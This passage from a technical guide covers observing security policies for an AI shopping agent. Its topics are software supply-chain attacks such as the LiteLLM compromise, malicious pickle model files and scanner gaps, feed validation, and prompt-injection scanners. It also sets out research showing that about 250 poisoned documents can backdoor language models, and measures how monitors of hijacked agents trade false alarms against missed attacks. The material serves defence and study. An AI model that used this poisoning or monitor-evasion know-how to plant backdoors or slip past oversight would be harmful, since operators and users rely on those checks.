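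A baseline can also include activity from an attack. StepSecurity's public profile of tj-actions/changed-files lists gist.githubusercontent.com among the destinations the action often contacts, probably because the data includes builds from the attack. After an incident, a team should remove the affected builds from its baseline, or the monitor may treat a repeat of the attack as normal.

### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

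On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran in its builds. Attackers had already compromised Trivy and apparently used it to steal LiteLLM's publishing credentials. CrowdStrike's *From Scanner to Stealer* reports that the attackers had redirected 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's GitHub action, the same technique used in the tj-actions attack. A scanner that runs inside a build can read the build's secrets, so the inventory should include scanners too.

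The malicious versions collected cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials, and sent them to models.litellm.cloud, an address that did not belong to the project. In version 1.82.7, the code ran only when a program imported the affected part of LiteLLM. Version 1.82.8 added litellm_init.pth, a type of file that Python processes whenever it starts, so once the package was installed, the code ran even if no program imported LiteLLM.

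Trend Micro explains that the attack was discovered because a bug in the attackers' malware made it start processes endlessly, which crashed a machine and led its users to investigate. PyPI received the first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload and quarantined the package 1 hour 12 minutes after that.

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. LiteLLM says they were available for only about 40 minutes, and an outside analysis that Willison cites counted 46,996 downloads over 46 minutes. PyPI runs the index, so its figures deserve more weight. The two counts work out to similar rates, about 800 and 1,000 downloads a minute, so the different time windows explain most of the gap.

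The next table sets out what each kind of observation could have told a company that installed version 1.82.8.

| Observation | What it would have shown | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Which machines had the version, once an advisory named it | That the version was malicious |
| Comparison with the approved version | A new version number and a new file that runs when Python starts | Whether the project had put the file there |
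| Comparison with the public source code | Code in the package that was absent from the source | The purpose of that code |
| Network log of builds | A connection to models.litellm.cloud | Thefts from developers' laptops |
| Deployment check in observe mode | A version that nobody had approved | The theft during the build |

Comparing the package with its source code offered the best chance of recognising the attack from the package itself, because the attackers had uploaded their versions straight to PyPI and the code on GitHub remained clean. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* treats such a mismatch as a warning sign, and Willison notes that the malicious versions had no matching release on GitHub. The check is practical, since LiteLLM ran it after the attack on every release from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6. The network log would have been harder to interpret, because a reviewer could easily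 mistake models.litellm.cloud for one of LiteLLM's own addresses.

Removing the package does not end the incident. Datadog Security Labs advises treating all credentials on any machine that installed either version as exposed, and looking for outbound traffic and leftover malware as well as the package itself. In August 2026 the security firm CloudSEK published new findings on the secrets exposed in the wider campaign. Corgea (2026) interprets them as showing that many teams had underestimated how much the attackers took in March, though the findings don't prove that every organisation named had installed LiteLLM. A company could check whether it had installed LiteLLM only if it still had its build inventories from March, which is a reason to keep them for a year or more.

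### Model files that run code

A model file contains the numbers that a model learned in training. Many model files use pickle, a Python format that stores an object as a series of instructions for rebuilding it. These instructions can call Python functions, including ones that run commands or open network connections, so loading a stranger's pickle file can mean running their code. Keras, a neural network library, carries a similar risk because a model's "Lambda layers" can contain custom code. The safetensors format avoids this problem by storing only the numbers and a description of how they are arranged.

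Hugging Face, the largest public hub for models, checks each newly uploaded model for unsafe pickle methods and flags any file that appears to use them, according to *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024). The flag is a warning label on the website, and people can still download the file. A program that fetches the model by name may never display the label. The hub is in effect running its scanners in observe mode, so a company that wants to block flagged files has to do so on its own machines.

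The labels can be wrong about both harmless and malicious models. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) tested them independently with models of both kinds. JFrog's scanner, one of those the hub uses, correctly marked Keras models with malicious Lambda layers as "Unsafe". But it gave the same label to models with harmless Lambda layers and wrongly described their code as malicious. Hugging Face displays the most severe label that any scanner assigns, so one scanner's false alarm determines the label users see.

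The missed cases in that test are more worrying. Two malicious models used Skops, a format that none of the scanners supported, and the hub labelled both "Safe". In its own inventory, a company is better off recording which scanner examined each file and whether that scanner could read the format, so that files no scanner could check are not listed as safe.

Scanners also miss some malicious pickle files. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) lists at least 14 pickle models that Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged. Most have names such as "pickle-scanner-bypass-smtplib-smtp", which suggests that people made them to test scanners. In that name, "smtplib" refers to Python's standard module for sending email. A scanner that looks for a fixed list of dangerous functions will miss any others.

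An alternative is to load the file on an isolated machine and record what it does. This reveals an unexpected network connection no matter which function opened it. It can still miss code that waits for a certain date or runs only when it finds real credentials.

Published error rates for scanners depend on which files are tested and counted. *DITTO* (2026), which presents a new scanner, compares it with others on 959 harmless and 92 malicious pickle models. Some of the harmless models come from a group that Hugging Face had marked "Unsafe", so the test includes files known to cause false alarms. The paper calculates error rates only on the files each scanner could process, and reports the share processed separately. A scanner that fails on difficult files can therefore have a low error rate and still leave many models unchecked. With only 92 malicious models, each miss raises the miss rate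 by about 1.1 percentage points. Malicious files also make up nearly 9 percent of the collection, probably far more than on a public hub, so a scanner's precision would be lower in ordinary use.

### Quarantine and delay

If a malicious package steals credentials during installation, a person reading the log an hour later can only limit the damage. Quarantine and delay can keep the package off the machine. Quarantine withholds a version until someone releases it, and delay makes the installer ignore versions younger than a set age.

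| Approach | Effect on LiteLLM 1.82.8 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Observation only | The package installs and steals credentials, and the log helps with the cleanup | Stolen credentials |
| Quarantine by PyPI | Downloads stop about two and a half hours after the upload | No protection for earlier users |
| Quarantine in a private registry | The version never reaches the company's machines | Later updates, and a registry to run |
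| Three-day delay in the installer | The installer skips the version, which PyPI removes within hours | Later updates |

A private registry is a company's own store of packages, and the company's machines install everything from it. Cloudsmith, which sells such registries, suggests holding new versions for 7 to 14 days. One setting then protects the whole company, unless a developer installs directly from PyPI.

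Teams can delay installing new releases without adding a new service. PyPI gives three days as an example, and Willison lists seven package tools that have added a setting for this since September 2025, including npm and Python's own installer, pip. Fixing versions in a lock file gives similar protection until someone updates the file. LiteLLM's official Docker image (a ready-to-run copy of the software) used fixed versions and was not affected by the attack. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installations were fetching whatever version was newest.

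Delaying an update is risky when the new version repairs a security hole, because attackers can use the hole while the company waits. Dependabot and Renovate, two common update tools, skip the delay for security updates by default. Delay also works only if somebody else finds the problem in time. The malware in LiteLLM crashed a machine within hours, but a less noticeable attack could easily go undetected for longer than a delay of three or even fourteen days.

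Delaying new versions also doesn't help when attackers change an old one. The tj-actions tags were old, so a rule that delays new versions would have let them through. Only a reference to a fixed commit would have kept the malicious code out. PyPI closed a similar gap in July 2026, when it began rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old.

The shop can estimate the effects of a delay without a long observation period. It can use its existing build records to count how many of last month's installations involved versions less than three days old, and how many of those contained urgent security fixes. When the rule holds back a harmless version, the shop usually loses only a few days' use of it, and can make an exception if the update is urgent.

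## Observing data sources and retrieved content

Data arrives continuously and soon goes out of date, so most checks on it have to run as it comes in. The shop can easily wait three days for a new package version, but not for a stock count or a customer's email.

Data enters the shop's system at three points. The shop fine-tunes its model (trains an existing model further) on past customer chats. While answering a customer, the agent fetches documents such as product manuals and emails. Suppliers also send regular files of prices and stock, called feeds, which update the live product database.

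| Point of entry | What to record | Example of a would-be block |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Origin and owner of each document, collection date, hash, overall distribution | A batch of chats goes into fine-tuning although some of them have no known source |
| Fetched documents | Address, owner, time of fetching, date of last update, any instructions a scanner detected | A supplier's manual with a hidden instruction reaches the model |
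| Live feeds | Supplier, schema, value ranges, distribution compared with last month, age of the newest record | A $1,900 sofa goes on sale for $19 |

Each point needs its own policy, partly because the errors last for different lengths of time. The shop can restore yesterday's prices in minutes. A bad document affects only the conversations that use it, although one of those may end in a refund. What a model learns from bad training data usually stays until someone retrains the model.

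### Validating a feed

Data validation is older than today's AI agents. *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, a 2019 Google paper by Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, argued that errors in the input data can cancel out any gain in a model's speed or accuracy, and that companies should treat data as a production asset as important as the algorithm. Much data validation now happens inside the tools that move and store a company's data.

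A supplier's nightly price file first has to match a schema, which lists its expected columns and the type of value in each. The file fails if the price column is missing or contains words. The next check compares the values with expected ranges. *Manage data quality with pipeline expectations*, a guide from the data platform vendor Databricks, gives examples that require a price of at least zero and a purchase date that is not in the future.

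The third check compares new data with old. Databricks' *Expectation recommendations and advanced patterns* has a rule that rejects any amount more than three standard deviations from the average of the last 30 days. This would work badly on a whole furniture catalogue. If prices average $600 with a standard deviation of $700, the rule accepts anything from −$1,500 to $2,700, so it passes the $19 sofa and rejects a genuine $3,200 dining table. Comparing each product with its own previous price would flag the sofa and accept the table.

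Finally, the team decides what happens to a record that fails a rule. The default in Databricks is "warn", which counts the invalid record but still writes it to the table, so a new rule starts in observe mode. "Drop" leaves the record out, and "fail" stops the update. Databricks collects no metrics under "fail", so a team should measure how often records fail a rule before switching it to that setting.

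A single test can also combine a warning with a block. In the documentation for dbt, a widely used data tool, the page *severity, error_if, and warn_if* describes a test that warns above 10 failures and returns an error above 1,000. If an engineer sets the test's severity to "warn" instead of "error", dbt ignores the error threshold, and even 50,000 bad rows produce only a warning.

Observe mode can weaken the comparison with old data, because the bad records it lets through become part of the history. Say delivery charges average $25 with a standard deviation of $1, so the three-deviation rule accepts $22 to $28. A fault then sets 3 percent of the charges to $105, and the system flags these records but keeps them. If the next check calculates its limits from that table, the average is $27.40 and the standard deviation about $13.70, so the rule now accepts charges up to about $68. The team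 should exclude flagged records from the history until someone has reviewed them.

Rules that test individual records also can't detect a feed that has stopped, because there are no new records to test. The sample freshness rule in Databricks' guide accepts any record updated after 1 January 2010, so it would accept last year's prices. The shop needs a scheduled job that checks the age of the newest price and warns when it exceeds, say, 36 hours.

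*Moving Fast With Broken Data*, which describes a validation system at Meta, reports that new batches of training data almost always have some corrupted features. Blocking every batch that contains an error would therefore be a mistake, because it would leave outdated models in use. But blocking too rarely puts broken models into production. It is hard to decide how much corruption should block retraining, and a period of observation at least shows how much is normal.

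### Write, audit, publish

The shop can hold back a suspicious price file without interrupting customers if the agent reads new data only after it passes its checks. Engineers call this pattern write-audit-publish. AWS demonstrates it on its data blog with Apache Iceberg, a table format that can keep parallel versions of the same table, called branches.

The example is a home monitoring system that records room temperatures. It works in three stages:

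1. **Write.** The system writes new readings to a staging branch. The people who use the data see only the main branch, which hasn't changed.
2. **Audit.** A rule requires temperatures between −10 and 50°C. The new data fails because a sensor has reported 105°C. The job filters out the wrong readings and puts the valid ones in an audit branch.
3. **Publish.** The job moves the main branch forward to match the audit branch, and users see the new readings.

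In the shop, the agent would keep quoting last night's prices during the audit. Holding back batches that fail the audit is already a form of enforcement, because bad data never reaches the main table. A team that doesn't yet trust its audit rule can observe it first by publishing every batch and logging the ones it would have held back.

The main drawback is delay. An hour's delay rarely matters for prices, but if the shop has one sofa left, the agent could sell it twice. AWS compares the pattern with a dead-letter queue, which sends valid records straight to the main table and puts invalid ones aside for later analysis. The queue is faster and simpler when only one program writes to the table, but with several programs, engineers have to keep the same checks working in each.

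A team also has to choose whether one bad record should hold back the rest of its batch. The system in the temperature example publishes the valid readings. Tubular Labs, whose system AWS describes in a separate post, publishes a batch only if it passes validation. Publishing the good rows of a price file is usually safe if the other rows keep their old prices. Orders and refunds refer to each other, so publishing part of a batch can be worse than publishing none of it.

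Netflix uses the pattern to audit thousands of tables, as the newsletter writer vutr explains in *How does Netflix ensure the data quality*. But a failed audit has to stop publication. Databricks warns that a failed check on a validation table does not stop other tables from updating, even if they read from that table. Engineers have to put the validation and the later work in separate pipelines and run the second only after the first succeeds.

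### Scanning fetched documents

A document can have the right format, a known owner and a recent date and still contain a prompt injection. To look for one, a team needs a content scanner, usually a classifier that estimates whether the text contains an attack. The log should include a copy of the scanned text, because a web page may change before a reviewer looks at it.

Some would-be blocks will be false alarms. For example, an assembly manual might tell the reader to "ignore the previous instructions if you have the 2024 model", which resembles a typical injection. The reviewer should also check whether the agent could have answered the customer without the document. If not, a block would have left the customer without an answer.

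AWS and Google both sell scanners that can run without blocking, but the scanners differ in what they return and who has to act on it.

| Scanner and setting | What it returns | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrock Guardrails, detect mode | A trace listing each filter's finding, its confidence and the action "NONE" | The operator, who reads the traces and can later switch the filter to blocking |
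| Bedrock's InvokeGuardrailChecks | A score from 0 to 1 for each check | The application, whose own code must withhold the text |
| Model Armor within Vertex AI, inspect-only | Findings in Google's logging service, if the operator has switched it on | The operator, who reads the log and can later switch to blocking |
| Model Armor called directly | An overall match result and a result for each filter | The application |

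Guardrails is AWS's set of filters for the text that enters and leaves a model. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces new capabilities to safely build generative AI applications* (2025) introduced detect mode that April, which previews what the filters would do. In the sample trace in AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a violence filter set to "HIGH" strength reports a detection with "LOW" confidence. High strength means a strict filter, so in enforce mode it would block this text even though the classifier has low confidence. If the text is harmless, the operator can lower the strength, rerun the test and change the action to blocking once the results look right.

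The newer InvokeGuardrailChecks API is a better fit for fetched documents. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) announced its launch in June, with prompt injection as a separate check. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* explains that an application can call it at any step, including after a tool returns a result and before the model reads it. The API never blocks, so moving from monitoring to enforcement means writing and testing code that acts on the score, using a threshold chosen by analyzing the log.

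Some checks locate problems more precisely than others. For personal data, AWS's *InvokeGuardrailChecks* lists where each match begins and ends in the text, so the application can remove it. For prompt attacks, an entry contains only a category and a severity score, according to AWS's *GuardrailChecksPromptAttackResultEntry*. If the shop submits a 60-page manual as one text, a high score doesn't show which page to read, so the shop should submit each passage separately and log the passage with its score.

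Google's Model Armor can also read the text inside files such as PDFs, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*. Vertex AI, Google's platform for running models, lets teams choose between "Inspect only" and "Inspect and block violations", according to Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings*. Google Cloud's reference pages list blocking as the software library's default, so a team that wants to observe without blocking should set the mode explicitly.

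The operator also has to enable logging. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide from a maker of testing software, explains that Vertex AI's replies leave out the detailed results for each filter. Getting those results requires using the logging service or calling Model Armor directly. Google Cloud's *Configure logging* says that operators can enable logging separately for models and for Google's MCP servers. A team that enables it only for models will have no record of scans of tool responses, even though many fetched documents arrive in those responses.

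Even with logging on, some text may go unscanned. Promptfoo notes that Vertex AI can skip the check and continue if Model Armor is unavailable. Log-only mode may also scan less than enforcement would. LiteLLM, the package from the March attack, can connect to Google's scanner, but LiteLLM's *Model Armor* says that its log-only mode does not scan tool-call arguments or documents embedded in a request. Scanning documents requires a mode that runs before or during the model call. Six clean weeks in log-only mode would therefore provide no evidence about attached PDFs. LiteLLM does record when the scanner fails to respond, and the shop should count those requests as unchecked.

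### How few documents can poison a model

Data poisoning means adding or altering training documents so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. The poisoned examples may look ordinary and contain no instruction for a scanner to find. They may create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Normal tests rarely include the trigger, so they usually miss the backdoor.

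Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), the attacker would need 260 million poisoned tokens. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

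Researchers tried to make models write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of normal text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens.

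The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Souly and colleagues measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is. Text was already noticeably damaged at a rise of 50, and the rise in the poisoned models exceeded 200 by the end of training.

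The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training data. They might not be enough for every model or attack, because 13 billion parameters is small by current standards and making a model write gibberish is a simple goal. In a related test with a backdoor that switched the model's language, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. The team did not test whether the backdoors would survive the realistic later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

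The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which is closer to what the shop does. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether the clean data contained 1,000 examples or 100,000. The shop therefore can't rely on the number of its honest chats to protect it. Strangers write half the text in those chats, although an attacker would also have to influence the replies.

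### Why overall statistics miss it, and what origin records add

A monitor of the whole dataset might track the average document length, the mix of languages or the share of text that looks like gibberish. Even if the monitor counted every poisoned token as gibberish, the attack would raise that share by only 0.00016 percentage points. If the share normally varied by 0.01 points from one month to the next, about sixty times as much, a threshold low enough to detect the attack would set off an alarm almost every month.

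A filter that reads each document separately has a better chance of catching a page that breaks off into random tokens, because such a page is conspicuous. Other kinds of poison may be harder to filter. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested defences that search whole datasets for suspicious samples and concluded that poisoning can survive them.

An origin record, which lists each document's address, owner or contributor, collection time and hash, lets the team look at smaller groups of documents. If 250 of a forum's 2,000 posts came from accounts created in the same week, the suspicious group makes up 12.5 percent of that source, even if it is a tiny share of all the data. The system can then report that it would have blocked a batch from one source, and a person can examine that batch.

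The record is also useful after an attack. Souly and colleagues point out that the attacker has to choose the poisoned samples before the defender inspects the dataset. Once somebody finds one bad document, the team can use the record to find others from the same origin and identify the models trained on them. This works only if the developer has kept the data and the records. A company that buys a finished model has neither, so it can only ask what the developer keeps and maintain its own records for fine-tuning.

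Recording only the name of the site a text came from may not be enough. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, show that attackers could insert text through public discussion areas on other people's web pages. A site name alone would attribute a stranger's comment to the publisher, so the record should also say which part of the page the text came from. A team might sensibly check comments more strictly than articles. Not every planted comment ends up in a training set, because developers filter what they collect. Graf and colleagues built a method called HALFLIFE to estimate whether such text remains after collection and filtering.

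Researchers have only begun to study what this could mean for agents. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026) notes that earlier studies of poisoned pretraining data all evaluated the text a chatbot writes. It examines whether such poison can survive all of an agent's training and cause an action in the agent's working environment. The paper also cites research in which the trigger never appears in the training data. Searching the data for a suspicious phrase would not find such a trigger, whereas grouping documents by origin doesn't require knowing the trigger.

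## Measuring false alarms and missed cases in the log

A policy's log mainly lists events that the policy would have blocked, whether it checks documents, packages or tool calls. To predict how the policy would perform in enforce mode, a team has to estimate how many of those events were harmless and how many unsafe events the policy missed.

### Why a small error rate produces mostly false alarms

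Three numbers determine a policy's precision: the base rate p, the recall s, and the false-alarm rate f, which is the share of harmless events that the policy flags. Out of N events, pN are unsafe, and the policy flags a share s of them, which gives spN true alerts. The other (1 − p)N events are harmless, and the policy flags a share f of those. Dividing the true alerts by all alerts gives the precision, and N cancels out:

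precision = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

Suppose a retailer's agents handle 100,000 interactions a day, and 1 in 10,000 is unsafe. The policy has a recall of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 3.8 percent, the rate Cartagena and Teixeira measured on legitimate requests (though they counted whole agent runs rather than single interactions). Ten interactions a day are unsafe, and the policy flags 9 of them. It also flags 3.8 percent of the 99,990 harmless ones, or about 3,800. Its precision is therefore about 0.24 percent, or one true alert in every 420.

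Higher recall would hardly improve precision. If the policy caught all ten unsafe interactions, its precision would still be only 0.26 percent. For half of the alerts to be true, the policy could raise no more than 9 false alarms a day. That requires a false alarm rate of f = sp / (1 − p), or about 0.009 percent, or one false alarm in about 11,000 harmless interactions.

The next table gives the precision for other base rates and false-alarm rates, with recall fixed at 90 percent.

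| Base rate | f = 3.8% | f = 0.5% | f = 0.05% | f = 0.009% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 19% | 65% | 95% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.3% | 15% | 64% | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.24% | 1.8% | 15% | 50% |

Most published tests contain a much higher share of attacks than this. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors that look for compromised or abnormal behaviour in agents. Attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 percent of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

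They then tested their own detectors. One had a recall of 77.1 percent and a false-alarm rate of 19.2 percent. Its precision would be 80 percent if half the runs were attacks. At an attack rate of 2 percent, precision would fall to 7.6 percent, with 12 false alerts for every true one, and at 0.1 percent it would fall to 0.4 percent. The detector's AUROC was 0.879. AUROC measures how well a detector ranks attacks above harmless runs, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It does not depend on how common attacks are, so a detector can score well and still produce mostly false alerts when attacks are rare.

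*StepShield* (2026) shows the same effect in a test of checks for rogue agents, where 8.1 percent of the runs are rogue. A language model acting as judge has a recall of 95.4 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5.6 percent, which gives a precision of about 60 percent. At the retailer's base rate, its precision would be 0.17 percent. Another check, which matches fixed patterns, catches 86 percent of rogue runs but also flags 78 percent of harmless ones. Its precision is 8.9 percent, barely better than the 8.1 percent a team would get by flagging runs at random.

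A benchmark with too many attacks can still help a team choose between policies. At any base rate, the policy with the higher ratio of recall to false-alarm rate has the higher precision. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that check citations, illustrates this by comparing the tools across a range of base rates. Their ranking stays the same, but at a base rate of 2 percent, GPT-5.1 has a precision of only 4.0 percent.

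The base rate is often a guess. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict an agent's unethical actions before they happen, assumes a base rate of 8 percent. That figure is the share of user queries that are malicious, used as the closest available substitute for the rate of bad behaviour by models. A team that also has to guess should calculate precision for several plausible base rates.

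### Measured false-alarm rates

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher rate than 3.8 percent. The researchers took recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents face prompt injections, and replayed them through a formal monitor, software that checks a sequence of events against rules written in logic. Five general rules required approval before an agent deleted something, switched off a protection, made a payment, sent data out or changed a setting. At least one rule fired in 36 of 123 harmless runs by GPT-4o, or 29.3 percent. The sample is small, so the 95 percent interval runs from 22.0 to 37.8 percent. Across 22 sets of runs from different models, the rate ranged from 16.7 to 34.8 percent.

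The false alarm rate was high because an AgentDojo user gives one instruction at the start and cannot approve later actions, so the rules fired on every payment and email, whether or not the user wanted it. The monitor fired on 79.2 percent of harmless runs in the banking tasks and 11.1 percent in the travel tasks.

Kekatos and colleagues then narrowed the payment rule so that it fired only if the recipient had not appeared in the account's earlier records. On 25 harmless banking runs, the rule's false-alarm rate fell from 44 to 24 percent, while the share of successful attacks it caught fell from 79.2 to 70.0 percent. Because 25 runs are too few to be conclusive, they also pooled 700 harmless banking runs from many models, and the change removed 75 false alarms among them. They consider the five general rules suitable for picking out runs for human review, but not for blocking.

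*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) studies checks that run just before an agent changes a database record. Someone else may have changed the record after the agent read it but before the agent writes to it. One check, a version guard, blocks the write if the record has changed in any way. In the furniture shop, this guard would stop a refund because a colleague had just corrected the customer's phone number. In a scripted test, it blocked 80 percent of the writes that followed a harmless change or an irrelevant one elsewhere. A check limited to the facts the action depended on blocked none of these writes, but it also let through all five hazards that its rules did not cover.

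The 80 percent figure would be a poor forecast for ordinary traffic because it counts only writes that coincided with a harmless change. The version guard's false alarms made up 36.4 percent of all decisions in the test. In a separate experiment, 16 programs changed records while the agents were working. As the researchers raised the share of harmless changes from 10 to 70 percent, the guard's false alarms rose from 4.8 to 45.5 percent of all attempts. A false-alarm rate therefore depends on the traffic as well as the policy, so a team has to measure it again when the traffic changes.

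Abbasi and colleagues found similar swings with AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta that uses a language model to judge whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user did not set. On harmless AgentDojo runs, it flagged 17.3 percent with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge and 3.8 percent with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The order reversed on AgentDrift, a benchmark that includes harmless runs resembling attacks, where the rates were 22.1 percent with Llama and 31.3 percent with Claude. A team that used only one of these benchmarks could easily have picked the wrong judge.

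The lowest rate comes from production traffic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe classifiers that Anthropic built to stop people from obtaining help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic ran them in observe mode on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and they flagged 0.05 percent of queries. (A caption in the appendix instead describes the refusal rates as coming from the first week after deployment.)

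Cunningham and colleagues do not separate true alerts from false ones, but together they made up 0.05 percent of events, so the false-alarm rate cannot have been noticeably higher than that. Any team can calculate this upper limit before reviewing any alerts by dividing the number of flagged events by the number of all events. At a rate of 0.05 percent, the retailer would get 50 alerts a day. If 9 of them were true, precision would be 18 percent.

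An earlier version of the classifiers, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the refusal rate on 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The new paper's rebuilt version of that design refused only 0.073 percent of production traffic. So most of the fall from 0.38 to 0.05 percent, which the paper presents as an improvement, probably comes from something other than the new design, such as different thresholds or traffic.

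The risk of false alarms also depends on the policy's subject. Few ordinary conversations resemble a request for help with a nerve agent, but a rule about payments has to distinguish violations from frequent legitimate payments.

The table applies the measured rates to the retailer's base rate of 1 in 10,000. The comparison is rough because Anthropic counted queries, while the other tests counted whole runs, which contain several steps and so more chances for a false alarm.

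| Check | Recall | False-alarm rate | False alarms per 100,000 harmless events | Precision at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five general rules, Kekatos and colleagues | 70.1% | 29.3% | 29,300 | 0.02% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama, on AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 17,300 | 0.05% |
| Language model as judge, *StepShield* | 95.4% | 5.6% | 5,600 | 0.17% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude, on AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 3,800 | 0.23% |
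| Anthropic's classifiers, production traffic | Unknown | At most about 0.05% | At most about 50 | Unknown |

### Estimating missed cases

Reviewing a policy's alerts measures its precision but not its recall. A policy with 40 true alerts may have missed no cases or 4,000, and its alerts would look the same, so staff also have to sample the events it did not flag.

In another example, a different policy flags 200 of the retailer's 100,000 interactions in a day. Staff review all 200 and find 40 unsafe, so the precision is 20 percent. They also draw 1,000 interactions at random from the 99,800 unflagged ones and find 1 unsafe. If that rate of 0.1 percent holds across all unflagged interactions, the policy missed about 100 unsafe ones. Its estimated recall is 40 / (40 + 100), or about 29 percent.

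This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on 1 unsafe interaction in a sample of 1,000. The exact 95 percent interval for the true rate runs from 0.0025 to 0.56 percent. The policy may have missed between 3 and 555 unsafe interactions, so its recall could be from 7 to 94 percent. Larger samples narrow the range slowly. The figures in the table apply if staff keep finding 1 unsafe interaction per thousand and need a minute for each review.

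| Unflagged interactions reviewed | Unsafe ones found | 95% interval for recall | Reviewing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 7% to 94% | 17 hours |
| 4,000 | 4 | 14% to 60% | 67 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 | 18% to 46% | 167 hours |

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly judge 1 harmless interaction in 1,000 to be unsafe, an audit of 1,000 will produce one "missed case" on average even when the policy has missed nothing. It is therefore worth having a second person check every interaction they judge unsafe, which takes little time because there are so few.

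Random audits are very unlikely to find very rare events. The policy with the 3.8 percent false-alarm rate misses one unsafe interaction a day among about 96,000 unflagged ones, so a random sample of 1,000 of them has about a 1 percent chance of including it. For such policies, the team has to look where missed cases are more likely, such as in customer complaints, disputed payments or alerts from a second detector. The cases it finds show that the policy misses some events, but they don't give an unbiased estimate of recall.

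A team can also attack its own policy and count how many attempts get through. Anthropic offered outside testers up to $35,000 to get past its classifiers and obtain detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues report about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours against the final system. The testers found one high-risk vulnerability, which the paper defines as an attack that gets answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's on more than five of the eight questions. This result indicates how much effort a successful attack takes, but not what share of real attacks the classifiers miss, because the testers' attempts are not a sample of what real attackers do.

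### How long to observe

An observation window should be long enough that the policy is likely to produce at least one true alert. In the first example, the probability that an interaction produces a true alert is sp = 0.9 × 0.0001 = 0.00009. The chance of no true alert in n interactions is (1 − sp)^n. Setting this to 5 percent gives n ≈ 3 / (sp), so a 95 percent chance of at least one true alert requires about 33,300 interactions.

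The retailer handles 33,300 interactions in eight hours, while a business with 10,000 a month would need more than three months to reach that number. Over those interactions, the policy would also raise about 1,265 false alarms, so staff might have to read more than a thousand alerts before they reached the true one. A single true alert proves that the policy can catch something, but it gives almost no information about the policy's recall.

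The same calculation applies when a team has seen no events at all. If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the team can be 95 percent confident that the event's true rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works because an event with a rate of 3/n has only about a 5 percent chance of not occurring in n trials.

One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged none of 825 harmless runs. By the rule of three, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.36 percent, and the paper gives an upper limit of 0.4 percent. If the rate were 0.36 percent, the detector's recall of 76.3 percent and the retailer's base rate would give a precision of about 2 percent. A policy's alerts could therefore be nearly all false even if its detector raised no false alarms in testing.

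The furniture shop wanted to flag no more than one harmless refund in a thousand. With no false alarms, it needs to log about 3,000 harmless refunds to be 95 percent confident that it has met this limit. One false alarm raises the number to about 4,700, and two raise it to about 6,300. In six weeks the shop's agent makes about 13,800 refund calls, nearly all of them harmless, so the shop can have up to 7 false alarms and still be 95 percent confident. With 13, the measured rate would be just under the limit, but the true rate could easily be above it.

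All these figures assume that the events are independent. If the 33,300 interactions came from 1,110 customers who each made 30 nearly identical requests, the log would contain little more information than 1,110 separate requests. With no false alarms, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate would then be closer to 0.27 percent than to 0.009 percent.

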